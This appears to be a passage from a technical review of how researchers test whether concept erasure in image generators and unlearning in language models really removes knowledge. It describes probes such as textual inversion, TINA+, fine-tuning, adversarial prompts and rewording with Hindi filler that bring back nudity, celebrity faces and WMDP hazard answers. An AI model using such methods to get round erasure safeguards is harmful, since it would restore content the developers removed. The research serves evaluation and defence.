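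The two ends of the table fit the distinction well. UCE and ESD-x leak under every probe, while gradient ascent never exceeds 6.5%. On their page for the conference version, Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing techniques rely on avoidance. Their evidence is indirect, because the share of unprompted images that contain churches is what distinguishes the two mechanisms, and the table doesn't report it. Measuring that share would be slow, since for a concept that appears in one of every 10,000 unprompted images, a tester would need 30,000 images from the original model alone to expect three examples.

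### Watching a concept disappear

Lu and colleagues looked for another sign of the mechanism in the pictures a model produces in place of the erased concept. They prompted models with the concept's name at increasing strengths of erasure and tracked how the pictures changed. If removal leaves the steering intact, the prompt should still steer the model toward Van Gogh's style, and the result should be the nearest style that remains likely. The substitutes should then resemble one another and diverge from the original gradually. If avoidance breaks the steering, the pictures should come to resemble unprompted ones, which vary widely.

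For each strength $s$, the researchers averaged the CLIP embeddings of 25 images per concept and measured how far this average had moved:

$$d(s) = \lVert \bar e_s - \bar e_0 \rVert$$

Here $\bar e_0$ is the average for the original model. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the distance grew roughly linearly. With ESD-x and ESD-u, it rose and then levelled off, as would be expected if the pictures had already become like those generated without a prompt. The example pictures fit this pattern, with gradient ascent and Task Vector often settling on one consistent substitute and the two ESD versions switching more abruptly to a mixture of subjects.

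Tracing is useful because it needs no attack, so a failed search can't mislead the tester. However, the shape of a curve depends on the scale of its horizontal axis, and strength means something different for each method. For Task Vector it is a multiplier on a fixed change to the weights, while for ESD it reflects how far training has gone. That difference could partly explain why one gives a straight line and the other a bend. The average embedding also hides variety, since a dog, a beach and a car can average to a point that resembles none of them. Avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a UCE edit that redirects "church" to "barn" should mostly produce barns.

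### Methods that fit neither type

Tracing, textual inversion and completion give similar results for Task Vector and gradient ascent, but other probes give different ones. According to provisional third-party figures for the study by Lu and colleagues, added noise brings the concept back in 11.0% of cases after Task Vector, four times the rate after gradient ascent, and classifier guidance brings it back in 30.2% of cases after Task Vector, compared with 3.7% after gradient ascent. One possibility is that Task Vector did make the concept less likely, but by a smaller factor than gradient ascent did.

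STEREO's results are mixed in a different way. Classifier guidance alone recovers only 5.8%, but completion, a ten-step start from the original model, recovers 21.2%. For Task Vector, classifier guidance recovers 30.2% and completion 6.1%. Completion helps only at the beginning, when the picture's layout forms, while classifier guidance acts at every step. The STEREO models seem to block the concept mainly at the beginning, while the Task Vector models seem to drift away from it later unless guidance continues. If so, "partly removed" describes two different conditions, and a tester needs at least two probes to distinguish them.

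ESD-u is also an imperfect fit for the avoidance group. Its 31.8% under textual inversion is less than half of UCE's score, although the two score similarly on unrelated concepts. Lu and colleagues name MACE as another method that fits neither type, but their tables contain no results for it. They present the two mechanisms as conceptual models and expect that future methods may need others.

### Could textual inversion replace the other probes?

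Lu and colleagues describe textual inversion as apparently the strongest of the five probes. Averaged over the seven methods, it recovers the concept in 34% of cases, compared with 33% for completion after ten steps, 22% for completion after five steps, 15% for added noise and 13% for UnlearnDiffAtk. Textual inversion and completion also rank the seven methods in the same order, apart from a near tie between STEREO and Task Vector. A developer who only wants to know which of several methods is weakest could run textual inversion and skip the other four probes.

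Despite its strong average, textual inversion has the highest score in the table for only three of the seven methods, UCE, ESD-x and RECE, all of which leak badly. Completion scores higher for STEREO and, narrowly, ESD-u, added noise does for Task Vector, and UnlearnDiffAtk does for gradient ascent. Some of these leads are small, and UnlearnDiffAtk and the noise-based probe benefit from repeated attempts. But STEREO's rise from 6.3% under textual inversion to 21.2% under completion is too large to dismiss. A developer who relied on textual inversion alone would mainly misjudge models that appear safe.

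Churches, for example, returned with added noise after both text probes had failed. Lu and colleagues' preprint attributes such recoveries to models like those made with gradient ascent and STEREO, but their later project page attributes them to UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u. If the preprint is right, noise exposes gaps in the most robust methods. If the project page is right, noise finds concepts that text searches missed in methods already known to leak. Either way, a failed textual inversion doesn't establish that a model has lost churches.

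Deeper access to the network does not guarantee a higher score either. In 2023, UnlearnDiffAtk brought back Van Gogh's style in a UCE model for 94% of prompts. Shi and colleagues injected directions into a UCE model's activations and brought the style back in only 15% of images. The models and detectors differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the more invasive probe was probably the less sensitive one for this style.

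### A second comparison, with three kinds of input

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared text prompts, learned words and inverted pictures on a different set of erased models. They also started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but erased the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They tested ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains small added modules against adversarial prompts. For each class they generated 150 images, using five prompt templates with 30 seeds each. They used GroundingDINO, a network that detects a named object anywhere in a picture, to check whether the object had returned.

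The learned-word and inversion probes were run in two ways. In the white-box version, the tester has the erased model's weights and optimises the input on that model. In the black-box version, the tester prepares the input on the public original model and tries it on the erased one.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
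| Learned word, black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned word, black-box, noisy pictures | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Learned word, white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted picture, empty prompt, black-box | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted picture, empty prompt, white-box | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The original model scores 96.1% when prompted with the concept's name. The erased models' scores in the first row are much higher than those Lu and colleagues report, perhaps because the GroundingDINO test counts an object detected anywhere in the image, while the ResNet-50 test counts it only if it is the top prediction.

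Receler shows the same pattern as STEREO. Training against adversarial prompts protects it well from Ring-A-Bell, but a word learned on the erased model recovers the concept in more than half the images. The tests disagree even more in the per-class results from Weng and colleagues. After Receler erased dogs, the model drew a dog for 2% of plain prompts, 2% of Ring-A-Bell prompts and 1% of prompts with a word learned on the original model, but for 92% of prompts with a word learned on the erased model. For birds, a word learned on the erased model succeeded in only 18% of images, but inverted pictures with an empty prompt succeeded in 91%.

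These learned words are more specific than those in the study by Lu and colleagues. Weng and colleagues trained a separate word for each reference picture, whereas Lu and colleagues trained on 100 pictures. It may be easier to learn a word that captures just one picture, which could partly explain why ESD reaches 91.1% here.

In the black-box rows, the result depends on where the tester prepares the input. A word learned on the original model probably ends up close to the concept's usual embeddings, which the erasure has already covered. Weng and colleagues added random noise of at most 8 units per pixel value to the reference pictures before training so that the word would drift away from those embeddings. With this small change, ESD's score rose from 41.2% to 74.0%.

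Inversion also gives evidence about how each method erases a concept. For UCE, noises found on the original model work as well as noises found on the erased model (95.2% and 94.9%), as expected if UCE leaves the model's unprompted behaviour almost unchanged. For ESD, the score drops from 92.9% to 57.3% when the noises come from the original model, so its training must have altered unprompted generation to some extent, even though Lu and colleagues class it as avoidance.

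When the concept's name is added during white-box inversion, ESD's score falls to 57.5% but UCE's stays at 91.2%, which supports the same reading. If UCE has redirected the name to something neutral, the name acts much like an empty prompt and barely steers the picture. In an ESD model, the name pushes the picture away from the concept.

With an empty prompt, the three methods score within two points of one another on white-box inversion, so the test is of little use for comparing them. Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods disrupt the link between text and image without fully erasing the concept. Their learned-word results support that conclusion more directly than inversion does, because the starting noise used in inversion can carry much of a specific picture.

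They also propose a defence, IRECE (Inference-time Robustness Enhancement for Concept Erasure). At one early step, the software uses cross-attention to find the regions of the latent linked to the concept. It marks them in a mask $M$, whose entries are 1 inside those regions and 0 elsewhere, and replaces them with random noise $\xi$:

$$z_t^{*} = (1-M)\odot z_t + M\odot \xi$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Under white-box inversion with an empty prompt, IRECE cut the recovery rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to about 54% for UCE. It doesn't change the weights, so the same network gives a high or a low score depending on the code around it. Private users can leave that code out, as they can with Safe Latent Diffusion.

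### Newer image models

Both comparisons use Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Weng and colleagues also prepared inverted noises on version 1.5 and passed them to erased models based on 1.4. Compared with the ordinary black-box test, recovery rose for ESD (57.3% to 89.9%) and Receler (79.0% to 90.5%) but fell for UCE (95.2% to 78.1%), although they report a consistent increase. The two versions share an architecture, so this test doesn't show how models with a different design would behave.

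For such models, the evidence here is a small pilot on FLUX.1-schnell by Shi and colleagues, in which the concept's direction did hardly better than random directions. The pilot doesn't show whether concepts are harder to recover from newer models or whether the probe was poorly suited to this one.

There are technical reasons to expect different results with FLUX.1-schnell, which processes text and image tokens together in a transformer and has no separate cross-attention layers of the kind that UCE edits. It also generates a picture in about four steps, so a handover after 5 or 10 of 50 steps has no direct equivalent. Probes can probably disagree on newer models too, since these also accept text, noise and changes to their activations, but the rankings in the tables may not hold.

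### What robustness costs

To measure side effects, Lu and colleagues asked each erased model for ten images of each of the twelve concepts it was supposed to keep. The original model draws these concepts recognisably about 78% of the time. UCE loses about three percentage points, Task Vector about 18, and STEREO and gradient ascent about 25. Methods that resist the probes better also tend to do more damage, and ranking the methods by accuracy on unrelated concepts gives almost the same order as ranking them by textual inversion.

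A rough calculation suggests that the robust methods don't resist probes merely because they leave the model bad at drawing everything. If general damage were the only difference between UCE and gradient ascent, textual inversion should recover about 71.2% × 52.2 / 75.0, or 50%, from gradient ascent, but it recovers only 0.6%. Most of that gap must come from something that affects the target concept more than the others, though general damage may still account for smaller differences between methods.

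Seven methods are too few to show that the trade-off is unavoidable. Gradient ascent is a crude technique, and a more selective edit might remove as much with less damage to other concepts. *VisualErase* reports zero recovery of Van Gogh's style with almost no loss of general image quality, but general quality is easier to preserve than the ability to draw particular neighbouring concepts.

It's also unclear how much of the loss counts as damage. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also affect related painters such as Edvard Munch. A developer who wants to stop imitations of Van Gogh may accept some loss of Munch, because a model that imitates Munch well could still come close to Van Gogh. They would have no reason to accept worse images of golf balls, and an average over twelve concepts doesn't separate the two losses.

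## Did the test find the knowledge or supply it?

Probes differ in how much information about the concept they give the model. Added noise contains none, while an inverted starting noise can encode a whole picture. A probe that supplies enough information can get a picture of a church from a model that never learned what a church looks like, and the tester will wrongly report residual knowledge. Testers can guard against this error with a negative control, by running the same probe on a model, or with an input, that cannot contain the knowledge.

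### A network that had learned nothing

Xiang and colleagues ran such a control while developing TINA+ (August 2026), the successor to their text-free inversion probe TINA. They tried to recover 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 pictures of Taylor Swift from a U-Net with random weights. The network had never been trained, so every recovery is a false positive.

| Inversion method | Van Gogh | Taylor Swift |
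|---|---|---|
| Standard DDIM inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with a noisy start | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

TINA recovered Van Gogh's style more often from this untrained network than from the STEREO model, where it succeeded on 44% of pictures.

The equation that TINA tries to satisfy at each step, $z_t = a_t z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)$, explains this. When a latent $z_t$ satisfies it exactly, one DDIM generation step from $z_t$ returns to $z_{t-1}$, because generation removes what inversion added. This holds for any weights $\theta$, including random ones. A more accurate inversion therefore makes false positives more likely, and TINA does score higher than standard inversion in the table.

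Suppose, as an extreme case, that a network predicts zero noise for every input. Inversion then multiplies the latent by $a_t$ at each step and ends at $z_T = \sqrt{\alpha_T}\,z_0$. With $\alpha_T = 0.005$, the "starting noise" is the picture itself at 7% of its original strength, and generation scales it back up. A randomly initialised network doesn't predict exactly zero, but Xiang and colleagues saw the same symptom. The latent's sum of squares fell during inversion, when it should have risen toward that of random noise.

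### Ruling out shrunken pictures

TINA+ penalises this shrinkage. Xiang and colleagues call the sum of squares $\lVert z_t\rVert^2$ the latent's energy and work out what it should be if someone had noised the picture in the ordinary way. Squaring the mixing formula $z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$ gives a picture term, a noise term and a cross term that averages zero. For a latent of $k$ numbers, the mean and variance of the energy are

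$$m_t=\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2+(1-\alpha_t)\,k, \qquad v_t=2(1-\alpha_t)^2k+4\alpha_t(1-\alpha_t)\lVert z_0\rVert^2$$

The energy score is the distance from that mean in standard deviations, and the penalty applies only when the energy is far too low:

$$r_t=\frac{\lVert z_t\rVert^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}, \qquad L_{\text{energy}}=\max(0,\,-r_t-10)^2$$

For a picture with $\lVert z_0\rVert^2 = 12{,}000$ and $k = 16{,}384$, the expected energy at the last step, where $\alpha_T = 0.005$, is about 16,360, with a standard deviation of about 181. The shrunken copy from the zero-noise example has an energy of 60, so its score is about −90 and its penalty about 6,400. Genuine inversions also drift somewhat from the mean, so TINA+ does not penalise deficits of up to ten standard deviations. It minimises the sum of this penalty and TINA's original loss.

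TINA+ also skips the first tenth of the inversion and starts from the picture mixed with real random noise, because at very low noise levels $v_t$ is so small that tiny numerical errors produce huge scores. The noisy start alone lowered the false positives to 28% and 60%, but the latents then shrank during the remaining steps. Only the penalty brought both rates to zero. On the original Stable Diffusion, the energy stayed within the tolerance, so the penalty had no effect.

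The pictures also broke down, so the zeros don't just reflect near misses by the classifier. For Taylor Swift, the visual distance measured by DreamSim, which is trained on human judgements, rose from 0.140 with TINA to 0.625 with TINA+.

### What TINA+ still recovers

With this artefact suppressed, Xiang and colleagues tested twelve erasure methods, eight for each concept in the table. The table also includes UnlearnDiffAtk, the strongest text attack on average, for comparison.

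| Concept | UnlearnDiffAtk, average | TINA+, average | TINA+, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57.5% | 91.7% | 73.7% to 100% |
| Van Gogh | 46.9% | 66.8% | 46% to 74% |
| Church | 49.8% | 89.5% | 78% to 94% |
| Garbage truck | 39.3% | 79.3% | 66% to 90% |
| Parachute | 56.8% | 88.5% | 80% to 94% |
| Tench | 32.3% | 75.0% | 64% to 82% |

The gap is widest for erasure methods that resist text attacks. After Scissorhands, a general unlearning method, had erased churches, no text attack recovered them in more than 4% of cases, while TINA+ did so in 90%. TINA+ also recovered Elon Musk's face from a STEREO model in 46% of cases and the singer Adam Lambert's in 64%, while every text attack scored zero. The result also held for PixArt, an image generator that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. After Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from it, the model drew none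 when prompted, but TINA+ recovered 42 of 50.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that current methods often hide a concept by cutting its link to text, leaving the visual knowledge in place. The comparison with an untrained network only partly supports this. It shows that the recovered pictures aren't shrunken copies, but an erased model, unlike an untrained one, still has knowledge of everything except perhaps the erased concept. Its knowledge of stone, windows and towers might be enough to turn a suitable starting noise into a church. Like the likelihood measure used with earlier inversions, the energy score can't rule this out, because it ignores the latent's direction.

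The church results fit both readings. TINA+ succeeds 90% to 94% of the time on seven of the eight methods, although UnlearnDiffAtk's success on the same models ranges from 4% to 98%. All seven methods may have left the same visual knowledge intact, or TINA+ may be able to get almost any church image out of almost any trained model. Xiang and colleagues also designed the penalty around the way the untrained network failed, so TINA+ scores zero on that network partly by design. A network that fails in another way might still produce false positives.

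The zero for the *VisualErase* model is evidence against the idea that TINA+ succeeds on any competent model. But the developers had trained that model specifically to redirect Van Gogh pictures, and a model that had never seen Van Gogh's work might well reproduce his pictures.

The missing control is a competent model that never learned the concept. Retraining Stable Diffusion without Taylor Swift would be expensive, but a tester can instead test the same model on photographs of private individuals taken after the training data was collected, since it cannot have learned those faces. If TINA+ reproduces these strangers as faithfully as it reproduces Taylor Swift, then reproducing her is little evidence that the model knew her. If the strangers' faces are blurred or altered and hers is not, the case for residual knowledge is much stronger. A face-matching network would have to score the results,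 since a celebrity classifier has no label for a stranger.

Rusanovsky and colleagues suggest that complete erasure may be intractable because so many starting noises lead to pictures of an erased concept. The same control is relevant here. If equally typical noises also lead to faces the model has never seen, their finding reflects how inversion works more than any failure of erasure.

### Bringing a concept back by retraining

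A tester who has the weights can also train the erased model briefly and see whether the concept returns. Liu and Zhang (2025) did this in two ways in *Erased or Dormant?*.

Their first probe runs ESD's training in reverse. ESD subtracts the difference that the concept's name makes to the noise prediction, and this probe adds it. The training target for the concept $c$ is

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c^{*},t)+\gamma\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big]$$

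where $c^{*}$ is a broader description and $\gamma$ sets the strength. For a church, $c$ might be "a photo of a church" and $c^{*}$ "a photo of a building". The probe trains the U-Net's attention layers for about 200 steps.

The second probe uses DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model a particular subject, such as someone's dog, from a few photographs. It links the photographs to a rare token in the prompt and trains the U-Net on

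$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_{\text{inst}},t)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t',c_{\text{class}},t)\rVert^2$$

The first term fits the model to the example pictures, using the prompt with the rare token, $c_{\text{inst}}$. The second uses ordinary pictures $z'$ of a general category to keep the model from overfitting. Liu and Zhang set $\lambda = 1$ and trained for 500 steps.

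The first version of the study covers ESD and UCE, and a revised version adds MACE, FMN, AGE and ConceptPrune. The table shows ResNet-50's average accuracy for ten objects in the first version. The original model scores 74.9%.

| Erasure method | After erasure | After reversed ESD training | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Recovery was also quick. For cassette players, reversed training took about six minutes and DreamBooth about four on one consumer graphics card. Liu and Zhang infer that both erasure methods suppress a concept only superficially and leave the deeper representations largely intact.

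How far the first probe supports that inference depends on which model produced the predictions in the target. The formula uses $\theta$, which suggests the original model, since the paper writes the erased model's weights as $\theta'$. But the paper's discussion of the results refers to signals within the erased model. In the earlier ESD example, the unprompted prediction is 0.10 and the erased model's prediction for "church" is 0.06, so the difference in brackets is −0.04, and adding it moves the target further from the concept. In the original model, the difference is +0.04. A target that leads toward churches after ESD therefore most plausibly came from the original model.

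The scores fit this explanation. On the ESD models, reversed training brought nearly every object back to about its original rate. French horns reached 100%, compared with 99.75% originally, and churches reached 74.5%, compared with 77%. For five painters, the average CLIP similarity returned to 0.217, close to the original model's 0.219. A full revival of dormant knowledge would produce similar scores. But if the original model supplied the targets, training copied its behaviour into the erased model, and we can learn little from the result about what the erasure had left behind.

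DreamBooth's results also suggest that some of the information came from outside the model. After UCE had erased chainsaws, DreamBooth raised accuracy on them to 98.5%, compared with 77.3% in the original model. For Caravaggio's style in the ESD model, the similarity score reached 0.971, compared with 0.226 in the original. A model that only regained its old knowledge should not exceed the original by so much, so the example pictures probably contributed a good deal. DreamBooth can also lower accuracy. UCE had erased golf balls poorly, leaving accuracy at 68.5%, and DreamBooth reduced it to 15%. A low score after tuning may therefore reflect the chosen pictures and prompt more than the erasure.

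### What fast relearning proves

People use DreamBooth to teach models subjects the models have never seen, so even a model that had lost a concept completely would be expected to produce it again after a few minutes of this training. Liu and Zhang acknowledge a tension between personalisation and erasure, since any tool for adding a subject can also add an erased one.

Their formal criterion has the same weakness. It holds that a concept was not genuinely removed if some small change $\delta$ to the weights and some prompt $c'$ give

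$$P_{\theta+\delta}\big(\text{image shows the concept}\mid c'\big)>0$$

A model that had never encountered the concept but could learn it from a few pictures would also meet this criterion, because the criterion measures how easily a model can learn, and good image models learn easily.

Comparing the erased model with a control that never learned the concept would be more informative. The tester gives both models the same pictures, learning rate and prompts, and counts the training steps each needs to produce the concept. Suppose the erased model draws churches in half its images after 40 steps. If the control needs 400 steps to reach the same rate, the erased model clearly had a head start. If the control needs 50, nearly all of the apparent recovery was ordinary learning.

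If the model is small, a laboratory can train one version with the concept and one without. For a large model, it can instead measure how quickly the model learns new subjects that appear nowhere in the training data. Ideally it would use several that are about as hard to learn as the erased concept, since a strange machine may be harder to learn than a church for reasons unrelated to memory. New subjects also help show whether erasure has damaged the model, because a model that learns everything slowly will relearn churches slowly, and a tester could mistake this for deep removal. If the model takes 300 steps to relearn churches and 320 to learn a new building, while the undamaged original learns the new building in 80, churches are slow to return because of general damage.

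Another approach is to keep the concept out of the tuning data. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues did this in *From Dormant to Deleted* with image classifiers that had unlearned particular training examples. After unlearning, the classifiers labelled about 50% of those examples correctly. Further training on the retained data alone raised this to nearly 100%. Because the tuning data contained none of the forgotten examples, this is much better evidence of residual knowledge than recovery through DreamBooth. The test still needs a retrained reference, because the retained pictures may resemble the forgotten ones closely enough to teach the right labels. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports a similar effect in language models. Tuning on unrelated mathematics problems raised accuracy on the forgotten subject for five of six methods, though for one of those five, general accuracy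 also rose.

For an image generator, the equivalent would be to tune the erased model on pictures of animals and furniture and then prompt it for a church. If it drew one, that would suggest the erasure was shallow enough for unrelated training to undo. If the tester does tune the model on pictures of churches, the variety of the results matters. A model tuned on photographs of one white wooden chapel that then draws Gothic cathedrals must have learned about cathedrals before the tuning.

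### The same question for words, classifiers and directions

Textual inversion raises the same doubt as DreamBooth because it was also designed to teach a model new subjects. It can supply less of a picture, though, because it adds only one vector. The natural control is to learn words for new subjects under the same settings. If a word learned from 100 photographs of an unfamiliar machine makes the model draw that machine, then a word that brings back a garbage truck is weak evidence that the model still had the concept. If words for new subjects produce only vague likenesses while the word for a garbage truck produces sharp, varied trucks, the model must be supplying most of the content.

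The lack of such a control also makes comparisons between probes harder to interpret. Xiang and colleagues report that a learned word recovered the tench from a STEREO model in 2% of cases and TINA+ in 66%. For nudity, the figures were 16.9% and 97.5%. They attribute the gap to a defence that protects the text route but not the visual one. But a single learned word has to cover the whole concept, while TINA+ fits a separate noise to each picture, so TINA+ would probably score higher even if both routes were equally open. Running both probes on subjects the model had never seen would show by how much.

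Lu and colleagues interpret classifier guidance as steering the model toward latents in which the concept survives. But the classifier has also learned the concept, so its gradient may supply what the model lacks. A suitable control is to train a second classifier in the same way on a subject missing from the model's training data and use it to guide the same model. If the subject appears, the gradient can supply a concept the model never learned. A separate control, using a classifier trained on randomly shuffled labels, would test whether any push of that size can undo the erasure.

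An injected direction needs a different kind of control. SAE-Audit takes its directions from the original model, and its random directions can't show how much the erased model contributes. A retrained reference model can't show this either, because two networks trained separately arrange their internal activations differently. A cat direction from the original model probably wouldn't represent cats in the retrained one, so the tester couldn't learn anything from a failure there.

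The control has to share the original model's internal arrangement but lack the concept. A tester can create this situation by teaching a copy of the original model a new subject with DreamBooth, computing the direction for that subject from the copy, and injecting it into the original, which has never seen the subject. If the subject appears, directions of this kind can add a concept to a model, and the direction may also have supplied the cats that SAE-Audit recovered. If the injection only disturbs the image vaguely, the recovered cats are better evidence that the erasure left the knowledge in place.

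For inpainting, the control is the detector's score with the hole left blank.

### When the detector is wrong

All these comparisons assume that the classifier is right when it detects a church. Classifiers sometimes mistake a barn or a blurred tower for one, and probes can make such errors more common.

A probe that optimises its output against the detector that later scores it can earn a high score without producing the object. The detector responds to patterns that usually accompany the object, and the optimiser can strengthen those patterns alone, so that a person looking at the picture sees only texture. Lu and colleagues lower this risk in their classifier-guided probe by steering with a small classifier on noisy latents and scoring the finished images with ResNet-50. Some risk remains because two networks trained to recognise churches may both rely on steeples and blue sky. Human raters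 who don't know which model made each picture provide a further check.

Even without optimising anything, a tester can favour the detector by selecting images it already recognises. For the celebrity tests, Xiang and colleagues kept only pictures that a celebrity classifier recognised, then used the same classifier to score the copies. Any process that copies those pictures closely enough will score well, which may be one reason why the untrained network reached 88% for Taylor Swift but only 60% for Van Gogh.

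The error that is easiest to calculate comes from making many attempts. If a detector wrongly finds the concept in a share $f$ of images that don't show it, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ images is

$$F_n = 1-(1-f)^n$$

With $f = 2\%$, this gives:

| Images per prompt | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 24 | 38% |
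| 50 | 64% |

A tester who makes 24 images for each of 50 prompts, and counts a prompt as a recovery if the detector flags at least one of its images, should expect about 19 false recoveries from a model that never draws the concept.

The inflation is smaller when one detector selects the image and another scores it. In the noise-based probe, for example, CLIP selects the best of 24 images and ResNet-50 scores it. The false-alarm rate would stay at 2% if the two detectors made unrelated errors and approach 38% if they made the same ones. The actual rate is somewhere in between, and can be measured by running the whole procedure, including the selection, on images that can't show the concept.

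That control also allows a correction. Suppose the erased model scores 60% under best-of-24 selection and the control scores 38%. If real recoveries and false alarms occur independently, the real recovery rate $r$ satisfies

$$0.60 = 1-(1-r)(1-0.38)$$

so $r$ is about 35%. Simply subtracting one rate from the other would give 22%, which is too low, because some prompts that produced a false alarm also produced a real recovery.

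Alternatively, the tester can use a stricter detector. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 2% across 24 images, the rate per image must be about 0.08%, or one in 1,200. Even if the detector raised no false alarms, the tester would need to check about 3,600 images without the concept to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

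## Do tests of language models disagree in the same way?

Tests of language models conflict too. Two ways of marking the same multiple-choice questions can lead to opposite conclusions. This happens even though language models look easier to test than image models, since a tester can ask about a forgotten fact directly and, if the question has a known answer, judge the reply without an image classifier.

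### How a language model unlearns facts

Researchers usually call concept erasure in language models "unlearning". The developer starts with a forget set, which holds the texts or questions the model should no longer know, and a retain set, which covers what it should keep. A language model predicts text one token at a time, and its training loss on a text $x_1,\dots,x_T$ is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

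where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_t$. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, warn that it is unstable on large models and often damages unrelated abilities. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model to prefer the forgotten responses less, and it degrades the model more slowly. Task vectors work as they do for image models. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know" or, like representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), push its internal activations on the forgotten material toward random values.

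Testers usually check for hazardous knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model without this knowledge scores about 25% by guessing. TOFU, another benchmark, contains questions about 200 invented authors, so a model can only have learned about them from TOFU's own data. To test for memorised passages, testers supply the opening words and check whether the model continues the text, often using ROUGE, which measures how much of the original wording the model reproduces.

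### Reading off the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compare two ways of marking a multiple-choice question. The letter method puts the question and the four labelled options in the prompt, then checks which of A, B, C and D the model considers the most likely next token. The text method shows only the question $q$ and picks the answer $a$, of $|a|$ tokens, with the highest value of

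$$\frac{1}{|a|}\log p(a\mid q)$$

Dividing an answer's log-probability by its length keeps long answers from losing automatically, but it can also favour them. A one-token answer with probability 0.25 scores −1.39. A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.2 and 0.5 scores −1.15 and wins, although its total probability is 0.10. The text method also requires the model to assign a high probability to the right answer's wording without seeing the alternatives, whereas a model shown the options only has to recognise the right one.

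Feng and colleagues briefly fine-tuned erased models on retained material and then tested them on WMDP's biology questions. Accuracy tended to return to the original model's level when measured by the letter method, but not when measured by the text method, particularly for NPO.

A prompt found by search produced a similar split. Enhanced GCG looks for a 100-token string that, when placed before questions about an erased concept, gets the model to answer them. With such a string, accuracy was 53.9% by the letter method and 26.3% when the model had to answer in words. The paper describes the second task both as free writing and as a choice among the four answer texts. If it was a choice, 26.3% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

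The task can change which erasure method looks better. Feng and colleagues adapted a measure of memorisation called the adversarial compression ratio, $|y|/|x^*|$, where $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model produce the text $y$. A high ratio suggests that much of the text came from the model, because the prompt was too short to contain it. They searched for additions to the prompt that made Zephyr-7B answer 100 questions from each WMDP subject, and counted a success when the addition was short enough.

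| What the model had to do | Success rate after RMU | Success rate after NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the right letter to the other three | Slightly below the original model | Slightly below the original model |
| Prefer the right letter to every other token | Far below | Far below |
| Write the answer in words | Below, in biology and cybersecurity | Often above |

A tester who used only the last task would conclude that NPO had made hazardous knowledge easier to extract, while one who used only the second would conclude that both methods worked well.

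Scores in the second task may be low partly because the model no longer replies with a letter. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. Zephyr-7B originally answered 66.5% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. After RMU, it gave a valid letter for only 37% of them. Its accuracy was 14.3% if replies without a valid letter counted as wrong, 38.7% on the questions it did answer, and 30.2% if the tester took the most probable of the four letters each time. The same model and prompts therefore gave scores both below and above the 25% expected from guessing. The 38.7% is weak evidence of leftover knowledge, because the questions that still drew a valid letter may have been the easier ones.

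### Rewording the questions

Jang and colleagues mainly studied whether rewording the questions could bring the answers back. They tested eight unlearning methods on models from three families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3). They turned the biology questions into conversations and poems, removed technical terms or replaced them with variables, translated the questions, and put unrelated filler text in English, Latin or Hindi before them. The table shows letter-method results for five of the unlearning methods. ELM stands for Erasure of Language Memory, PB&J for PullBack & proJect, RR for Representation Rerouting and TAR for Tamper Attack Resistance. The last column gives results on a 100-question test of general knowledge.

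| Erased model | Original questions | With Hindi filler | Best rewording | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM, Zephyr | 30.2% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 61.9% |
| ELM, Mistral | 28.9% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 56.0% |
| ELM, Llama 3 | 34.5% | 59.2% | 59.2% | 60.0% |
| RMU, Zephyr | 30.7% | 30.1% | 34.2% | 60.8% |
| RMU, Llama 3 | 27.7% | 28.0% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| PB&J, Llama 3 | 32.3% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 61.2% |
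| RR, Llama 3 | 32.4% | 32.3% | 32.7% | 58.5% |
| TAR, Llama 3 | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.0% | 47.4% |

ELM failed in every model family. A separate run scored Zephyr's written replies, and its accuracy reached 57.3% with Hindi filler. The filler has nothing to do with biology, so it can't have supplied the answers, just as random noise can't supply an image model with the concept of a church. Jang and colleagues don't know why Hindi works so much better than Latin or English.

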